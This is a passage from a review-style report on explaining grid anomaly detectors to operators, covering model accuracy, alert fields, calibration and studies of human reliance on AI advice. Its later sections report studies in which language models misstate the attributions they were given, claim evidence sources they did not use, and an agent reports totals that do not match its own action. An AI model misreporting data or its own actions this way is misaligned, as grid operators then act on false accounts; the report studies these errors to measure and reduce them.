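Newer models did not restore the advantage. Islam and Shihavuddin compared LightGBM with three newer neural networks, FT-Transformer, TabM and TabICLv2. TabICLv2 is a pretrained tabular foundation model that takes labelled rows as context and needs no further training. The three newer models scored between 0.63 and 0.77 on the random split, well below LightGBM's 0.905. On held-out files, all four scored between 0.59 and 0.60.

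None of these studies tested an EBM, a rule list or a small decision tree on held-out files, so they don't show that a readable model would match LightGBM. But even a readable model that did no better than guessing would score only about 0.09 lower. With scores this low, a company would gain more from better data than from choosing between the two kinds of model.

### How far the grid results generalise

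Classifying the type of event is harder still. In *Stop Early, Stay Simple*, Rashid, Hira and colleagues (2026) held out whole files from the same dataset and tested models on sorting rows into five classes: normal operation, physical faults or maintenance, and three kinds of attack. No model scored above 0.45 in macro-F1, including tree ensembles that used all 128 inputs. The data-injection attacks are designed to imitate real faults, which makes those two classes hard to separate, but the researchers have not established how much this lowers the scores.

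They also tested whether a complicated method of choosing which data a detector reads was worthwhile. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning chose one source at a time, such as network traffic or electrical measurements, and decided when to stop and give a diagnosis. On data from a digital substation testbed at TU Delft, with whole runs held out, this system scored 0.80, while a tree ensemble that read only network traffic scored 0.87.

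The highest average score, 0.93, came from tree ensembles combined with a simple stopping rule. The program reads the sources in a fixed order and stops once the current ensemble's confidence is high enough, after reading 57% of the sources on average. An engineer can understand that rule completely, but the ensembles that make the diagnosis remain black boxes. Rashid and colleagues therefore show that a readable part of a system can replace a more complicated one without losing accuracy.

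Overlapping windows can leak information between training and test data, as neighbouring rows can. *PTMTD* (2026) presents a deep network that reads the Mississippi State and Oak Ridge data in windows of 20 rows, with a new window starting at every row. It uses 80% of the windows for training. If developers split these windows at random, about 96% of the test windows have a neighbour in training that shares 19 of their 20 rows. Developers can avoid this by dividing the recordings into training and test sets before cutting them into windows.

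Which group to hold out depends on what will be new to the detector in use. *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models* (2026) treats a random split as the best case and considers holding out a whole state or everything recorded on one date. For a fault detector, the equivalent might be a substation or a storm. The number of independent groups matters more than the number of rows. Islam and Shihavuddin treat their 78,368 usable rows as 15 replicates, one per file.

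Simulated data can hide differences between models by making the task too easy. Islam and Shihavuddin also simulated false data injection on test grids with 14 and 118 buses, using false values that passed the residual test. The best conventional detectors scored 0.996 and 0.997. These data had no near-copies, and holding out whole days lowered LightGBM's score by less than 0.03. But when several detectors score close to 1, comparing their scores can't show which would work best with worn sensors, missing readings or an unfamiliar grid layout.

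Most of the direct evidence for readable models on grids also comes from simulations. Akhtar and colleagues tested their EBM only on simulated faults at the middle of one line, and the decision tree that matched a random forest at controlling substations ran on a simulated grid. Both results are encouraging, but neither shows how many real faults the model would miss.

### Training a readable model to copy a black box

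When labelled events are scarce, a developer can train a black box first and use its outputs as labels for a readable model. A smart-meter project in 2026 did this with a year of hourly readings from 200 buildings. The developers used an ensemble of boosted trees to label the unlabelled readings, then trained an EBM on the result. They report that the EBM performs as well as the ensemble.

Unlike a surrogate, which explains a detector that stays in service, the EBM here raises the alerts itself, so its curves show how it reached each decision. The company can retire the ensemble and no longer needs to check whether the two models agree.

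However, an EBM can match the ensemble's labels and still be inaccurate. Suppose, for illustration, that the meters record 100 true anomalies, and the ensemble flags 70 of them along with 30 normal readings. An EBM that copied every flag would score 100% against the ensemble's labels, but its recall and precision would both be 70%. It would also make the ensemble's mistakes look well reasoned. For example, if the ensemble mistook every public holiday for a faulty meter, the EBM would show a clear curve linking holidays to meter faults.

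The developers need a separate test set that people have checked, with cases from buildings that neither model has seen. It should include readings that neither model flagged, to reveal anomalies that both missed. With a readable copy, an engineer can also see the holiday curve and correct it before the detector goes into service.

### The detector and the operator together

A detector's recall is the share of events it flags, but an event is still missed if the operator dismisses the alert. If r is the recall and a is the share of true alerts that the operator accepts, the detector and operator together catch a share r × a of events. Suppose a black box has a recall of 99% and operators accept 80% of its true alerts, so that together they catch 79.2% of events. A readable detector with a recall of 97% would catch more if operators accepted over about 81.6% of its true alerts (0.792 / 0.97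 ≈ 0.816).

| Readable detector's recall | Acceptance needed to match the black box |
|---|---|
| 97% | 81.6% |
| 95% | 83.4% |
| 90% | 88.0% |
| 85% | 93.2% |
| 79% | Impossible |

A small loss of recall is therefore easy to make up if operators accept more of the true alerts, but a large loss would require them to accept nearly every one. Only trials with operators can show whether readable reasons raise acceptance at all.

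The calculation leaves out false alarms. In the earlier illustrative case, a false-positive rate of 0.5% produced about 500 false alerts a day. A readable detector with a rate of 0.6% would produce about 600, and the extra 100 would take nearly 17 hours to check at ten minutes each. The readable detector would still save time overall if the reasons it gives cut the average check to less than about 8.4 minutes. Acceptance of true alerts would also rise if operators simply accepted every alert, but they would then act on 600 false alarms a day as well.

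Accepting an alert too late may be no better than rejecting it. An operator who needs ten minutes to trust an alert from a black-box model may still prevent a transformer failure that develops over days, but not a blackout that develops in five minutes.

The formula also assumes that operators are equally likely to accept any true alert. The two extra events in 100 that the black box flags may be subtle ones, such as small changes to a few measurements, which operators are more likely to dismiss. If they dismissed all of these, the black box's higher recall would not increase the number of events caught. If they accepted them and one was a serious attack, catching it could prevent more damage than catching many ordinary faults with the readable detector's help.

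## What an alert should tell the engineer

An anomaly score shows that something is unusual, but a fault and a broken sensor can get the same score. Telling them apart often requires evidence from outside the detector: whether readings from neighbouring sensors also changed, whether a relay operated, and whether the sensor itself was working. A good alert summarises that evidence in a few lines that an engineer can check against other screens.

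### Eight fields

| Field | Engineer's question | How the program fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Place and time | Where is it, and when did it start? | Finds the first reading outside its expected range and looks up the sensor's location |
| Probability | How likely is a real event? | Counts how many similar past alerts proved true |
| Leading factors | Which readings are unusual, and by how much? | Ranks the readings by their share of the score and prints each beside its expected value |
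| Neighbours | Do nearby sensors show it too? | Compares each neighbour's change with the change a real event would cause there |
| Possible causes | What speaks for and against each one? | Checks readings and logs against a list of signs that engineers have written for each cause |
| Past cases | What did this turn out to be before? | Finds the most similar past alerts and prints their recorded outcomes |
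| Training range | Has the detector seen conditions like these? | Compares load, generation and lines in service with the training data |
| Next check | What should I do first? | Looks up the test that would best separate the remaining causes |

The start time of an anomaly can differ from the time of the alert, because some attacks are detected only after other equipment has reacted. An alert that shows both times lets the engineer look for the cause in the right part of the record.

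An alert should show the leading factors, which come from a feature attribution or the detector's residuals, as measured and expected values. An engineer can quickly check "Current 1,450 A, expected 310 A" on another screen, but not a SHAP share of 0.31. The alert should also state whether the expected value comes from circuit laws or past data. Two or three factors are enough if they account for most of the score. If they account for only 40% of it, the alert should show that percentage.

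Readings from neighbouring sensors can be consistent without being the same. A short circuit lowers voltage most at the fault and less further away, so a flat reading is strong evidence against a fault if the sensor is next to the suspected location, but weak evidence if it is three lines away. The program can use a simulation of the grid to get the expected dip at each sensor.

The program needs more than electrical data to separate causes. Alihodžić and colleagues note that an attack can look like a natural disturbance to anyone who sees only one type of data, and they recommend analysing measurements and network logs together. A physical fault should change currents, voltages and relay states in a consistent way. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* adds that the anomaly may be an inconsistency between the cyber and physical data. For example,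 if SCADA shows a breaker as open but also shows 200 amperes (an invented figure) flowing through it, either the breaker position or the current reading is wrong, even though each looks normal alone.

Past cases help only if someone has recorded how they ended, including false alarms. *An Agentic AI Pipeline for Appliance-Level Energy Anomaly Detection and LLM-Driven Recommendations* (2026) describes a system for household and building appliances that stores operators' corrections. When a new event matches a correction by appliance, pattern and time of day, the system adds that correction to the instructions for its next diagnosis, which is meant to reduce repeated false alarms. On a grid, this could hide a real fault that occurs at the usual hour for routine switching. It would be safer to keep the new alert and show the engineer the earlier false alarms.

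The training-range check has to consider conditions in combination. For instance, a load of 1,200 megawatts and a solar output of 900 megawatts may each appear in the training data, but if the high load always came after dark, the two never appear together.

### Turning a score into a probability

To estimate the chance that an alert with a score of 0.91 is a real event, the company needs a record of past alerts that people have checked. The score doesn't mean the chance is 91%. The numbers below are illustrative.

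| Anomaly score | Past alerts | Real events | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| 0.95 to 1.00 | 50 | 45 | 90% |

An alert with a score of 0.91 would therefore show a 40% probability of being real. Probabilities are calibrated if they match how often alerts prove real. If the program gives 50 new alerts a probability of 40%, about 20 of them should prove real. If only five do, its probabilities are too high.

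A calibrated probability can still be of little use if it averages over very different groups of alerts. Suppose the company splits the 100 alerts in the third row by whether the neighbours agreed and the sensor was healthy. Of the 38 alerts that passed both checks, 36 were real (95%), compared with only four of the other 62 (6%). The original 40% was correct on average but described neither group. The estimates are also rougher for small groups. Here, the 95% could plausibly be anything from 83% to 99%, and the 6% anything from 3% to 15%, so the alert should print the counts as well.

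Calibration also depends on how common events are. If a storm makes real events ten times as frequent and nothing else changes, the odds that a 40% alert is real rise from 2:3 to 20:3, which is a probability of 87%. A company could keep separate tables for storms and calm weather. It also has to decide what to do with alerts that nobody checked, because counting them all as false would make the probabilities too low.

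Asking a language model for the probability instead would be risky. *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis* (Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues, 2025) found that language models diagnosing faults from industrial sensor data often had trouble calibrating their predictions when faults recurred.

### Two alerts with the same score

Both alerts below are invented. The detector gives each a score of 0.91.

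| Field | Alert 1 | Alert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Place and time | Line 12 at Northfield, 14:03:07 | PMU at Eastgate, 14:20:31; drifting since 13:35 |
| Probability of a grid event | 95% (36 of 38 similar alerts) | 6% (4 of 62 similar alerts) |
| Leading factors | Phase A current 1,450 A, expected 310 A; phase A voltage 0.62 of nominal, expected 1.00 | Voltage angle to next substation 26.6°, expected 5.0°; current and voltage magnitude as expected |
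| Neighbours | 3 of 3 show a dip on phase A: 0.74, 0.83 and 0.91 of nominal | 0 of 3 show any change |
| Evidence for the likeliest cause | Short circuit: high current with low voltage, and a relay picked up | Clock fault: the PMU lost its clock signal at 13:35 |
| Evidence on other causes | Switching: none logged. Sensor fault: neighbours agree | Power swing: line flow steady at 180 MW. Clock jamming: not ruled out |
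| Past cases | 5 most similar: 5 short circuits | 5 most similar: 4 lost clocks, 1 wiring fault |
| Training range | Inside | Outside: no training data recorded without a clock signal |
| Next check | See whether the line 12 breaker opened, then fetch the relay record | Send a technician to the clock receiver; ignore this PMU's angles until then |

A relay "picks up" when its own measurement crosses its setting, which is the step before it orders a breaker to open.

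The score and the location do not distinguish these alerts. The leading factors help a little, because high current with low voltage is typical of a short circuit, but a jump in angle may or may not be a real power swing. With the neighbouring readings, the relay and the clock status, the engineer can tell the alerts apart.

The second alert's numbers also fit a clock fault. A PMU measures angles against a shared clock, and on a 60-hertz grid the wave goes through 360 degrees 60 times a second. A clock error of one millisecond shifts the angle by 360 × 60 × 0.001, or 21.6 degrees, which is the gap between 5.0 and 26.6. The power on a line is roughly proportional to the sine of the angle between its ends, so a real change of that size would have raised the flow about fivefold, but the flow recorded by SCADA didn't change.

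Alert 2 is a false alarm about the grid, but the clock still needs repair. If the program had printed only the score and the angle, an operator might have reduced the flow on a healthy line.

The evidence in the first alert is strong because it comes from several instruments, but an engineer should still know which of them are independent. If the relay and the PMU take their current readings from the same instrument transformer, a defect in it would distort both readings, and the relay would add little evidence. The neighbouring voltages would still be independent evidence, unless an attacker had falsified them too.

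Each alert also needs a short version for the top of the screen. The first could read "Probable short circuit, phase A, line 12 at Northfield. Current 1,450 A, expected 310 A. Relay picked up. Check the breaker." The second could read "Probable clock fault, Eastgate PMU. Neighbours and line flow normal."

### One alert per event

*Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 140 American transmission control centres process data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds. One short circuit can disturb many of those measurements at once. In an illustrative case, the fault on line 12 triggers the detector at four PMUs and also produces six low-voltage alarms, two relay messages and two breaker messages. These 14 messages arrive within seconds and meet the usual definition of an alarm flood.

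Grouping consecutive flags from one PMU would not merge these messages, because they come from different places and systems, so the program also needs a rule based on the grid's layout. For example, it could merge messages that start within ten seconds of each other and come from places no more than two power lines apart. The operator would see one alert marked "14 messages" and could open the list.

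Grouping messages under one suggested cause can hide a second event. An attacker might open a breaker during a storm, when engineers would be unlikely to notice one more message. To reduce this risk, the program can check whether the suggested cause explains each message. A short circuit on line 12 explains low voltage nearby but not a login to a relay at another substation, so the program should show the login message separately.

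### Seconds, minutes and the next day

Protective relays have to act without waiting for an explanation. The heat a current produces in a conductor grows with the square of the current, so 1,450 amperes heat the line about 22 times as fast as 310. Relays therefore compare local measurements with settings that engineers have calculated and tested beforehand. These settings define in advance the reason for opening the breaker, and the relay's record shows afterwards which one the current crossed. A detector that analyzes five-second windows, like Hu and Cheng's, will often raise its alert after the relay has acted.

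Some changes in demand are also too fast for people to follow. The engineering news site AZoM reports that data centres can change their demand sharply within tens of milliseconds. Todd Hay, a researcher at the government laboratory PNNL, told the site that these changes call for automated tools that reduce the data to something a person can act on.

| Time after the event | Who or what acts | Explanation that fits |
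|---|---|---|
| Well under a second | Relay | None; the approved setting is the reason |
| Up to a minute | Operator | Place, likeliest cause, two readings, neighbours, next check |
| Up to ten minutes | Operator and support staff | Evidence on each cause, past cases, attribution by signal |
| The next day or later | Protection or data engineer | Full attributions, repeated runs, counterfactuals, relay and recorder waveforms |

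For many detectors, computing the explanation takes less time than reading it. Fung and colleagues found that sensor rankings can improve during the first half-minute, so a program could show a ranking immediately and revise it later. It should mark the revision, or an operator who has already called a substation may not notice that a different sensor now ranks first.

When engineers review the event later, they can use methods that would have been too slow or too detailed while it was happening, such as rerunning the explanation from the moment the fault began or comparing several baselines. They can then add the result to the record of past cases.

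### What control-room products show

The available product descriptions come from the companies that sell the products. In *How AI Identifies Potential Threats to the Power Grid*, the software company PSI describes PSIdetect, which it developed with the energy company E.ON. PSI says the product compares measurements with expected behaviour and shows an anomaly score, a time stamp, a location on a network map and a green, yellow or red light. Staff can open further details, such as statistics and the current scores of all monitored equipment.

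That covers place and time well. PSI also describes calculating how likely an operating state is, based on the values usually measured at a transformer. This differs from the probability that an alert is true. A solar eclipse, PSI's example of a harmless cause, can produce a very unlikely grid state when nothing is broken.

According to PSI, analysis begins after the alert, when staff check whether the cause is a defective sensor, a wrongly entered parameter, equipment tampering, or an unusual situation. PSI suggests comparing the alert with the control system's operating log. A program could do part of this comparison and print the result under "possible causes". PSI also lets users switch the detector off during a major fault to avoid unnecessary messages. Grouping the messages would be safer, since a detector that is off can't find a second event. PSI says the product detects relevant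 deviations reliably, but its description gives no recall or false-positive rate.

In the press release *Themis Intelligence Introduces Utility Knowledge Base (UKB) and Human-Guided Intelligence (HGI) Framework* (2026), Survalent promises recommendations that staff can trace to control-room procedures, emergency plans and engineering standards. These recommendations could fill in the "next check" field with a step from the utility's own manual. Survalent says people remain responsible for every action. It reports no test of whether the recommendations are right.

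### Tying sentences to numbers

A program can write the short version of an alert without a language model. *MorphoSHAP* (2026), which explains image classifiers, inserts the results of its Shapley calculation into fixed sentences to avoid invented statements. Such templates could produce the short messages for the two illustrative alerts. But templates work only for situations someone has foreseen, and they can't answer an operator's follow-up question.

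Language models can stray from the numbers they are given, so researchers have looked for ways to prevent this. One way is to supply the attribution as data instead of a picture. Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026) did this in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework*, for a neural network that detects faults from three currents and three voltages. Their program gives a language model the prediction, the top inputs, the direction of each input's influence and two reliability scores, along with a fixed prompt for five short points.

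The scores of 1.00 for fidelity and 0.998 for stability are nearly perfect, but they apply only to the SHAP values. Fidelity measures whether these values add up to the network's output, and stability measures how little they change when the input changes slightly. Nanduri and colleagues did not measure errors in the generated text, and their own prose shows how easily such errors arise. They write that the SHAP values for one misclassified event seemed to point to a fault, but the listed values add up to −0.45, which lowers the starting value of 0.445 to about zero, or "no fault".

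*A Rule-Aware Prompt Framework for Structured Numeric Reasoning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) also gives the language model the grid's operating rules, measurements on a common scale, and a fixed output format. Otherwise, according to the paper, a model's answers can depend on how the numbers are written. *Explainable Post-Disaster Grid Observability Recovery Using Human-Oversight Agentic LLMs* (2026) takes a stricter approach, leaving all calculations to validated tools that work out the order in which to restore PMUs after a disaster. The language model runs the tools and answers operators' questions about the result.

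Test results support that division. *PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026) tested ten language models on 200 power-system questions without any tools. The models answered 39% correctly overall, and the best, GPT-5.4, answered 73.5%. On questions about which voltage, loading or generator limits a grid would break, GPT-5.4 got 62.5% right and took a median of more than three minutes per answer, a large part of the ten minutes an operator may have. Newer models may do better, and GPT-5.4's own results improved when it was given a power-flow solver and verified network data.

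Across the ten models, 78% of answers were correct when the question could be answered, but only 41% were correct when missing information made it unanswerable and the right response was to say so. The prompts did not encourage the models to abstain, so a grid company should at least add an instruction to do so and test whether it works. In the second illustrative alert, a model that ignored the missing clock signal would probably describe a power swing.

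### Counting the errors in the text

To measure errors, researchers have a second language model extract each input's value, direction of influence and rank from the text. A simple program then compares these with the SHAP table. *How good is my story?* (2024), which introduced these measures, also reversed the directions in the table before giving it to the models. A model that followed the table should have matched the original directions only about 4% of the time, but some matched them up to 30% of the time. These models seem to have written what sounded plausible instead of what the table showed.

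*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) reports the same pattern in newer models. In the study, five models explained unfavourable decisions about loans, jobs and education, using the three inputs with the largest SHAP values.

| Model | Values correct | Directions correct | Ranks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
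| gpt-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| mistral-large-2512 | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| ministral-14b | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

Even with the best direction accuracy, 98.6%, the texts still need checking. If each alert names three factors and errors are independent, about 4% of texts would give the wrong direction for at least one factor. For the earlier illustrative detector, with 510 alerts a day, that would be about 21 texts a day. With gpt-4o-mini's accuracy, nearly two-thirds of the texts would contain such an error.

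Of the reversed directions, 86% turned a point in the person's favour into a reason for the unfavourable decision. In a third of the student cases, all three leading inputs favoured the student, and two of the models then presented strengths as risks. These are not grid data, but a model that has to explain a false alarm may similarly present evidence of normal operation as evidence of a fault.

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) uses the check to correct the text before anyone reads it. When the program finds a mismatch, it reports the input and the type of error, and the language model rewrites the text. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of texts with errors fell from 30 in 100 to 6 after one revision and 3 after two. Feedback that spelled out each correction left 8 or 9 texts with errors. Adding a model that gave feedback to make the prose smoother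 lowered the accuracy of the ranking on four of the five datasets.

The figure of three in 100 may be too low for two reasons. First, the checker that guided the revisions also counted the remaining errors, so it could miss the same mistake twice. Second, He and Martens count an unstated value as correct, so "the current is high" never counts as an error. An alert should therefore have to state the value.

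Checking a statement against the SHAP table also doesn't show whether it is true of the grid. *GridAnchor* (2026) checks messages from AI agents that run a simulated grid against the grid's physical state. The forecasting agent's statements about load were outside the tolerance 0.46% of the time, but each message contained many statements, so 17.3% of messages had at least one such error. The dispatching agent, a small language model, produced a false statement in 0.38% of steps, usually a total for reduced generation that did not match its own action. The checker caught all 18 errors of that kind. An alert with eight fields also contains many statements, so a company should count the alerts with any error as well as the share of wrong statements.

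A model might reach a correct diagnosis from the wrong evidence, for example by copying "short circuit" from an operator's note without using the measurements. Zhao, Yue and Wang (2026) tested for this in *Task-Conditional Faithfulness Auditing of Multimodal LLMs for Grid Diagnosis*. They removed the grid layout, the measurements and the incident text one at a time and recorded how much the answer changed. They then compared these changes with the sources the model claimed to have used and with those that engineers had listed beforehand as necessary.

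Researchers tested three small models on simulated grids with 39 and 118 buses. The models' claims matched the engineers' list only slightly better than their behaviour did. In 89 cases with misleading or conflicting text, the models failed the audit. The researchers then restricted the evidence or hid the text that gave away an answer, and asked again. Average performance rose from 0.45 to 0.89 in the 75 cases where they could compare both answers. Because they repeated only failed cases, some of the gain might have come from asking twice.

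PNNL is preparing more realistic tests. In May 2026, it launched EVE@PNNL, a programme based in its control-room simulator, where grid operators can try AI tools without affecting a real grid, according to AZoM. In July, it announced work with Amazon Web Services on neuro-symbolic AI, which combines machine learning with explicit knowledge and reasoning, here about grid physics. The aim is to sort information for operators during events such as wildfires, hurricanes and attacks, with fewer of the false statements that language models produce. AZoM reports no results yet. A useful trial would include many alerts like the one from Eastgate, where almost all the evidence points to a healthy grid, and count how often the system describes a fault anyway.

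## Whether explanations improve operators' judgement

Explanations help people judge a machine's advice in some experiments, but in others they only make people more likely to agree with it. Factory workers found more defects and rejected fewer good products when heatmaps showed them where to look, but paid online workers who saw an AI's reasons did no better than those who saw only its confidence. Three studies with grid staff measured trust, workload or solution quality, but none tested whether explanations help operators tell true alerts from false ones.

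### Appropriate reliance

Operators rely on a detector appropriately if they accept its true alerts and reject its false ones. Measuring this requires both the share of true alerts they accept (a) and the share of false alerts they accept (b). Both shares are 100% for an operator who accepts every alert and zero for one who dismisses every alert. A useful explanation widens the gap between a and b. If an explanation raises both equally, operators accept more alerts but are no better at telling true ones from false ones.

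Extra compliance can help or hurt, depending on the share of alerts that are true, q. The share of correct decisions is

q·a + (1 − q)·(1 − b)

If an explanation raises both a and b by 10 percentage points, the share of correct decisions rises by 8 points when 90% of alerts are true, but falls by 9.6 points when only 2% are true, as in the earlier detector example.

Higher reported trust is not evidence that operators rely on a tool appropriately. In their grid simulator trial, Wenskovitch and colleagues used a questionnaire in which people rate statements about a tool's reliability, competence and understandability, and about their faith in it and attachment to it. They distinguish overtrust, which leads people to rely on a tool when they shouldn't, from distrust, which leads them to reject a capable one. A rating of 4 out of 5 could reflect overtrust in a poor detector or sound judgement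 of a good one.

### How checking turns into approval

Automation bias can develop even when no one is careless. Suppose 95% of a detector's alerts are true and each takes ten minutes to check. An operator who checks 20 alerts spends more than three hours to find, on average, one mistake. A colleague who approves all 20 without checking them makes the same decision on 19 of them and finishes in minutes. Every approval that turns out well makes the next check seem less worthwhile. The log still records a human decision for each alert, so the company may not notice that it has lost a safeguard.

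When nearly all alerts are false, the same reasoning leads operators to dismiss them routinely. An explanation can interrupt a habit of dismissing or approving alerts if it gives the operator something quick to check. It can also strengthen the habit of approval, because reading a plausible reason can feel like checking it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, similarly describe overreliance as treating a system's suggestions as strong guidelines and not looking for more information.

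### Explanations compared with confidence

Many early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake reviews, people alone were 51% accurate, the AI was 87% accurate, and people with the AI's help were 75% accurate. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have improved their results, whether or not it helped them spot the AI's mistakes.

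Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which the AI and people were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was 84% accurate on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words that supported the answer. Each condition had about 100 participants. They learned after each question whether they were right. On the review tasks, they earned a small bonus for each correct answer and a larger one if their accuracy exceeded 90%, which they couldn't reach by copying the AI.

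On beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone and 89% accurate when they saw the AI's answer and confidence. With an explanation of the answer added, they were 88% accurate, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations had no significant benefit on the other two tasks either. On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations of the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

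The confidence figure was already a useful warning, because seven of the AI's eight mistakes on each set of 50 reviews were among the 25 on which it was least confident. An explanation could add little unless it helped people work out the right answer for those reviews.

Bansal and colleagues also showed people the reasons for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but this did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, which also depends on whether they can find the right answer after doubting a wrong one.

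More participants called the AI's help useful when they saw explanations written by a person than when they saw only the AI's confidence, but their answers were not significantly more accurate. The figures were 70% and 57% on the beer task, and 63% and 45% on the logic questions. A grid company that judged its alerts by a staff survey could pay for explanations that people like but that don't improve their decisions.

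### The average over 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Providing explanations with the AI's output made no significant difference.

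This result is weaker evidence against explanations than it first appears, because the experiments the analysis compares also differed in task, participants and design. The average effect can be near zero even if explanations help in some settings and hurt in others. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on other factors, such as the type of AI, but they had too few studies to test this.

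The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered much more. When people were better alone, the combination beat them by 0.46. When the AI was better alone, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues cite, the AI was 73% accurate at identifying birds and people were 81% accurate, but together they reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was also 73% accurate, but people were 55% accurate and the combination reached 69%. Vaccaro's team thinks people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

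For grid alerts, either the operator or the detector could have the advantage. An operator may know that a crew is testing a capacitor bank, while a detector may pick up a small change across 24 signals that no one could see by eye. Explanations seem most likely to help when the operator has information that could contradict the detector, as with the capacitor test.

### Heatmaps in a factory and in radiology

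The strongest positive evidence comes from people doing their normal work. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked workers at a Siemens factory to approve or reject electronic products after inspecting images of them. Each worker assessed 200 images, for a total of 9,600 assessments, which implies 48 workers, the whole available workforce of one shift. Every worker saw a reference image of a faultless product and the AI's quality score from 0 to 100. Senoner and colleagues randomly assigned workers to two groups, one of which also saw a heatmap marking the likely location of any defect.

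They ran a similar experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays each.

| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
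| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Balanced accuracy of the AI alone | 95.6% | 95.6% | 82.2% | 82.2% |

With heatmaps, the factory workers relied on the AI more appropriately in both respects. They found more defects, and the balanced accuracy figures imply that the share of good products they rejected fell from about 4.8% to 0.4%. Both groups took about five seconds per product. Workers without heatmaps did worse than the AI alone because they overruled too many of its correct predictions. Those with heatmaps did slightly better than the AI on average, and 73% of them beat it.

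The radiologists' gain, by contrast, came entirely from healthy X-rays. They found the same share of lesions with and without heatmaps, but the share of healthy X-rays they wrongly called diseased fell from about 32% to 23% with heatmaps. They also overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes, which suggests that some of the gain came from following the AI more often. A grid detector does not usually send an all-clear for an operator to accept, so this benefit might not carry over to grid alerts.

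The factory and radiology results would have very different effects in a control room. The illustrative detector raises 510 alerts a day, ten of them true. If explanations changed acceptance as they did in the factory, the operator would accept on average 0.5 more true alerts and about 52 fewer false ones each day. If they changed it as they did for the radiologists, the operator would accept one more true alert and about 35 more false ones. These estimates are rough because the experiments also counted predictions that nothing was wrong, but they show why a grid trial has to measure acceptance of true and false alerts separately.

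### Why the results differ

A likely reason Senoner and colleagues found a benefit when Bansal and colleagues didn't is that the factory heatmap made the AI's answer easy to check. The heatmap showed the worker where to look, and the reference image showed what should be there. If the marked component was present and undamaged, the worker could reject the warning at once. Confidence scores alone can't explain the difference, because the comparison groups in both studies had them.

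By contrast, highlighted words in a review show what supported the AI's answer, but the reader still has to weigh them against the rest of the text. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a reader might stop at a highlighted sentence of praise and miss a negative ending. X-ray heatmaps fall somewhere in between, because they show where to look but leave the radiologist to decide whether the marked area is a lesion.

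For grid alerts, a bar chart of SHAP values resembles the highlighted words because it describes the detector's reasoning. A display of measured values beside expected ones, with neighbouring readings and relay records, is closer to the factory heatmap with its reference image. If this inferred comparison holds, operators would gain more from evidence about the grid than from evidence about the model.

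Independent knowledge also seems to matter. In Bansal and colleagues' book-review task, the AI mostly made mistakes on reviews that people usually judged correctly by themselves. When the AI was wrong, explaining its answer raised accuracy by 5% in this task but lowered it in the other two. General expertise may not be enough, since Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant, and the radiologists were experts. An operator needs knowledge relevant to the particular alert, such as whether a switching operation was due that afternoon.

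The effect of time is harder to isolate. The clearest benefit came from the fastest task, in which factory workers took about five seconds per decision, compared with about 17 seconds for a review and a minute for a logic question. The benefit probably depends on whether people can check the explanation in the time available. They can check a heatmap at a glance, but comparing 24 bars with several control-room screens might take longer than investigating without the bars. Neither study varied the time limit, so this too remains untested.

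### What the grid studies measured

The simulator trial by Wenskovitch and colleagues came close to testing reliance, but it was a pilot with one participant. The participant worked through seven scenarios on a 118-bus model grid, with and without advice from a neural network called ACAT. When a line or transformer failed, ACAT suggested optional remedies, such as shifting generation or disconnecting customers. The researchers recorded heart rate, completion time, trust, and a penalty that grew with the amount of equipment the participant adjusted.

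Trust in ACAT was low even when it seemed to help. In one scenario, the penalty fell from 369 without ACAT to 182 with it, although the participant had already seen the problem once, which may account for some of the improvement. The participant also took nearly twice as long with ACAT and still trusted it less than the printed procedures. In five of the seven scenarios, average trust in ACAT was between 1.7 and 2.3 out of 5, while trust in the procedures was at least 3.

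The participant had good reason to be cautious. ACAT identified places by bus number instead of substation name, and it often recommended cutting off customers, which operators treat as a last resort. The participant solved every scenario without cutting off customers and said that interpreting the advice took longer than finding a solution unaided. A clear explanation of poor advice should lower trust, and Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude that making a system more transparent may not be enough to build it.

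The participant's confidence was not a reliable guide either. In another scenario with ACAT, the participant found a complete solution in the practice window, then left out one step on the main console, confident that the rest would be enough, but some equipment stayed outside its limits.

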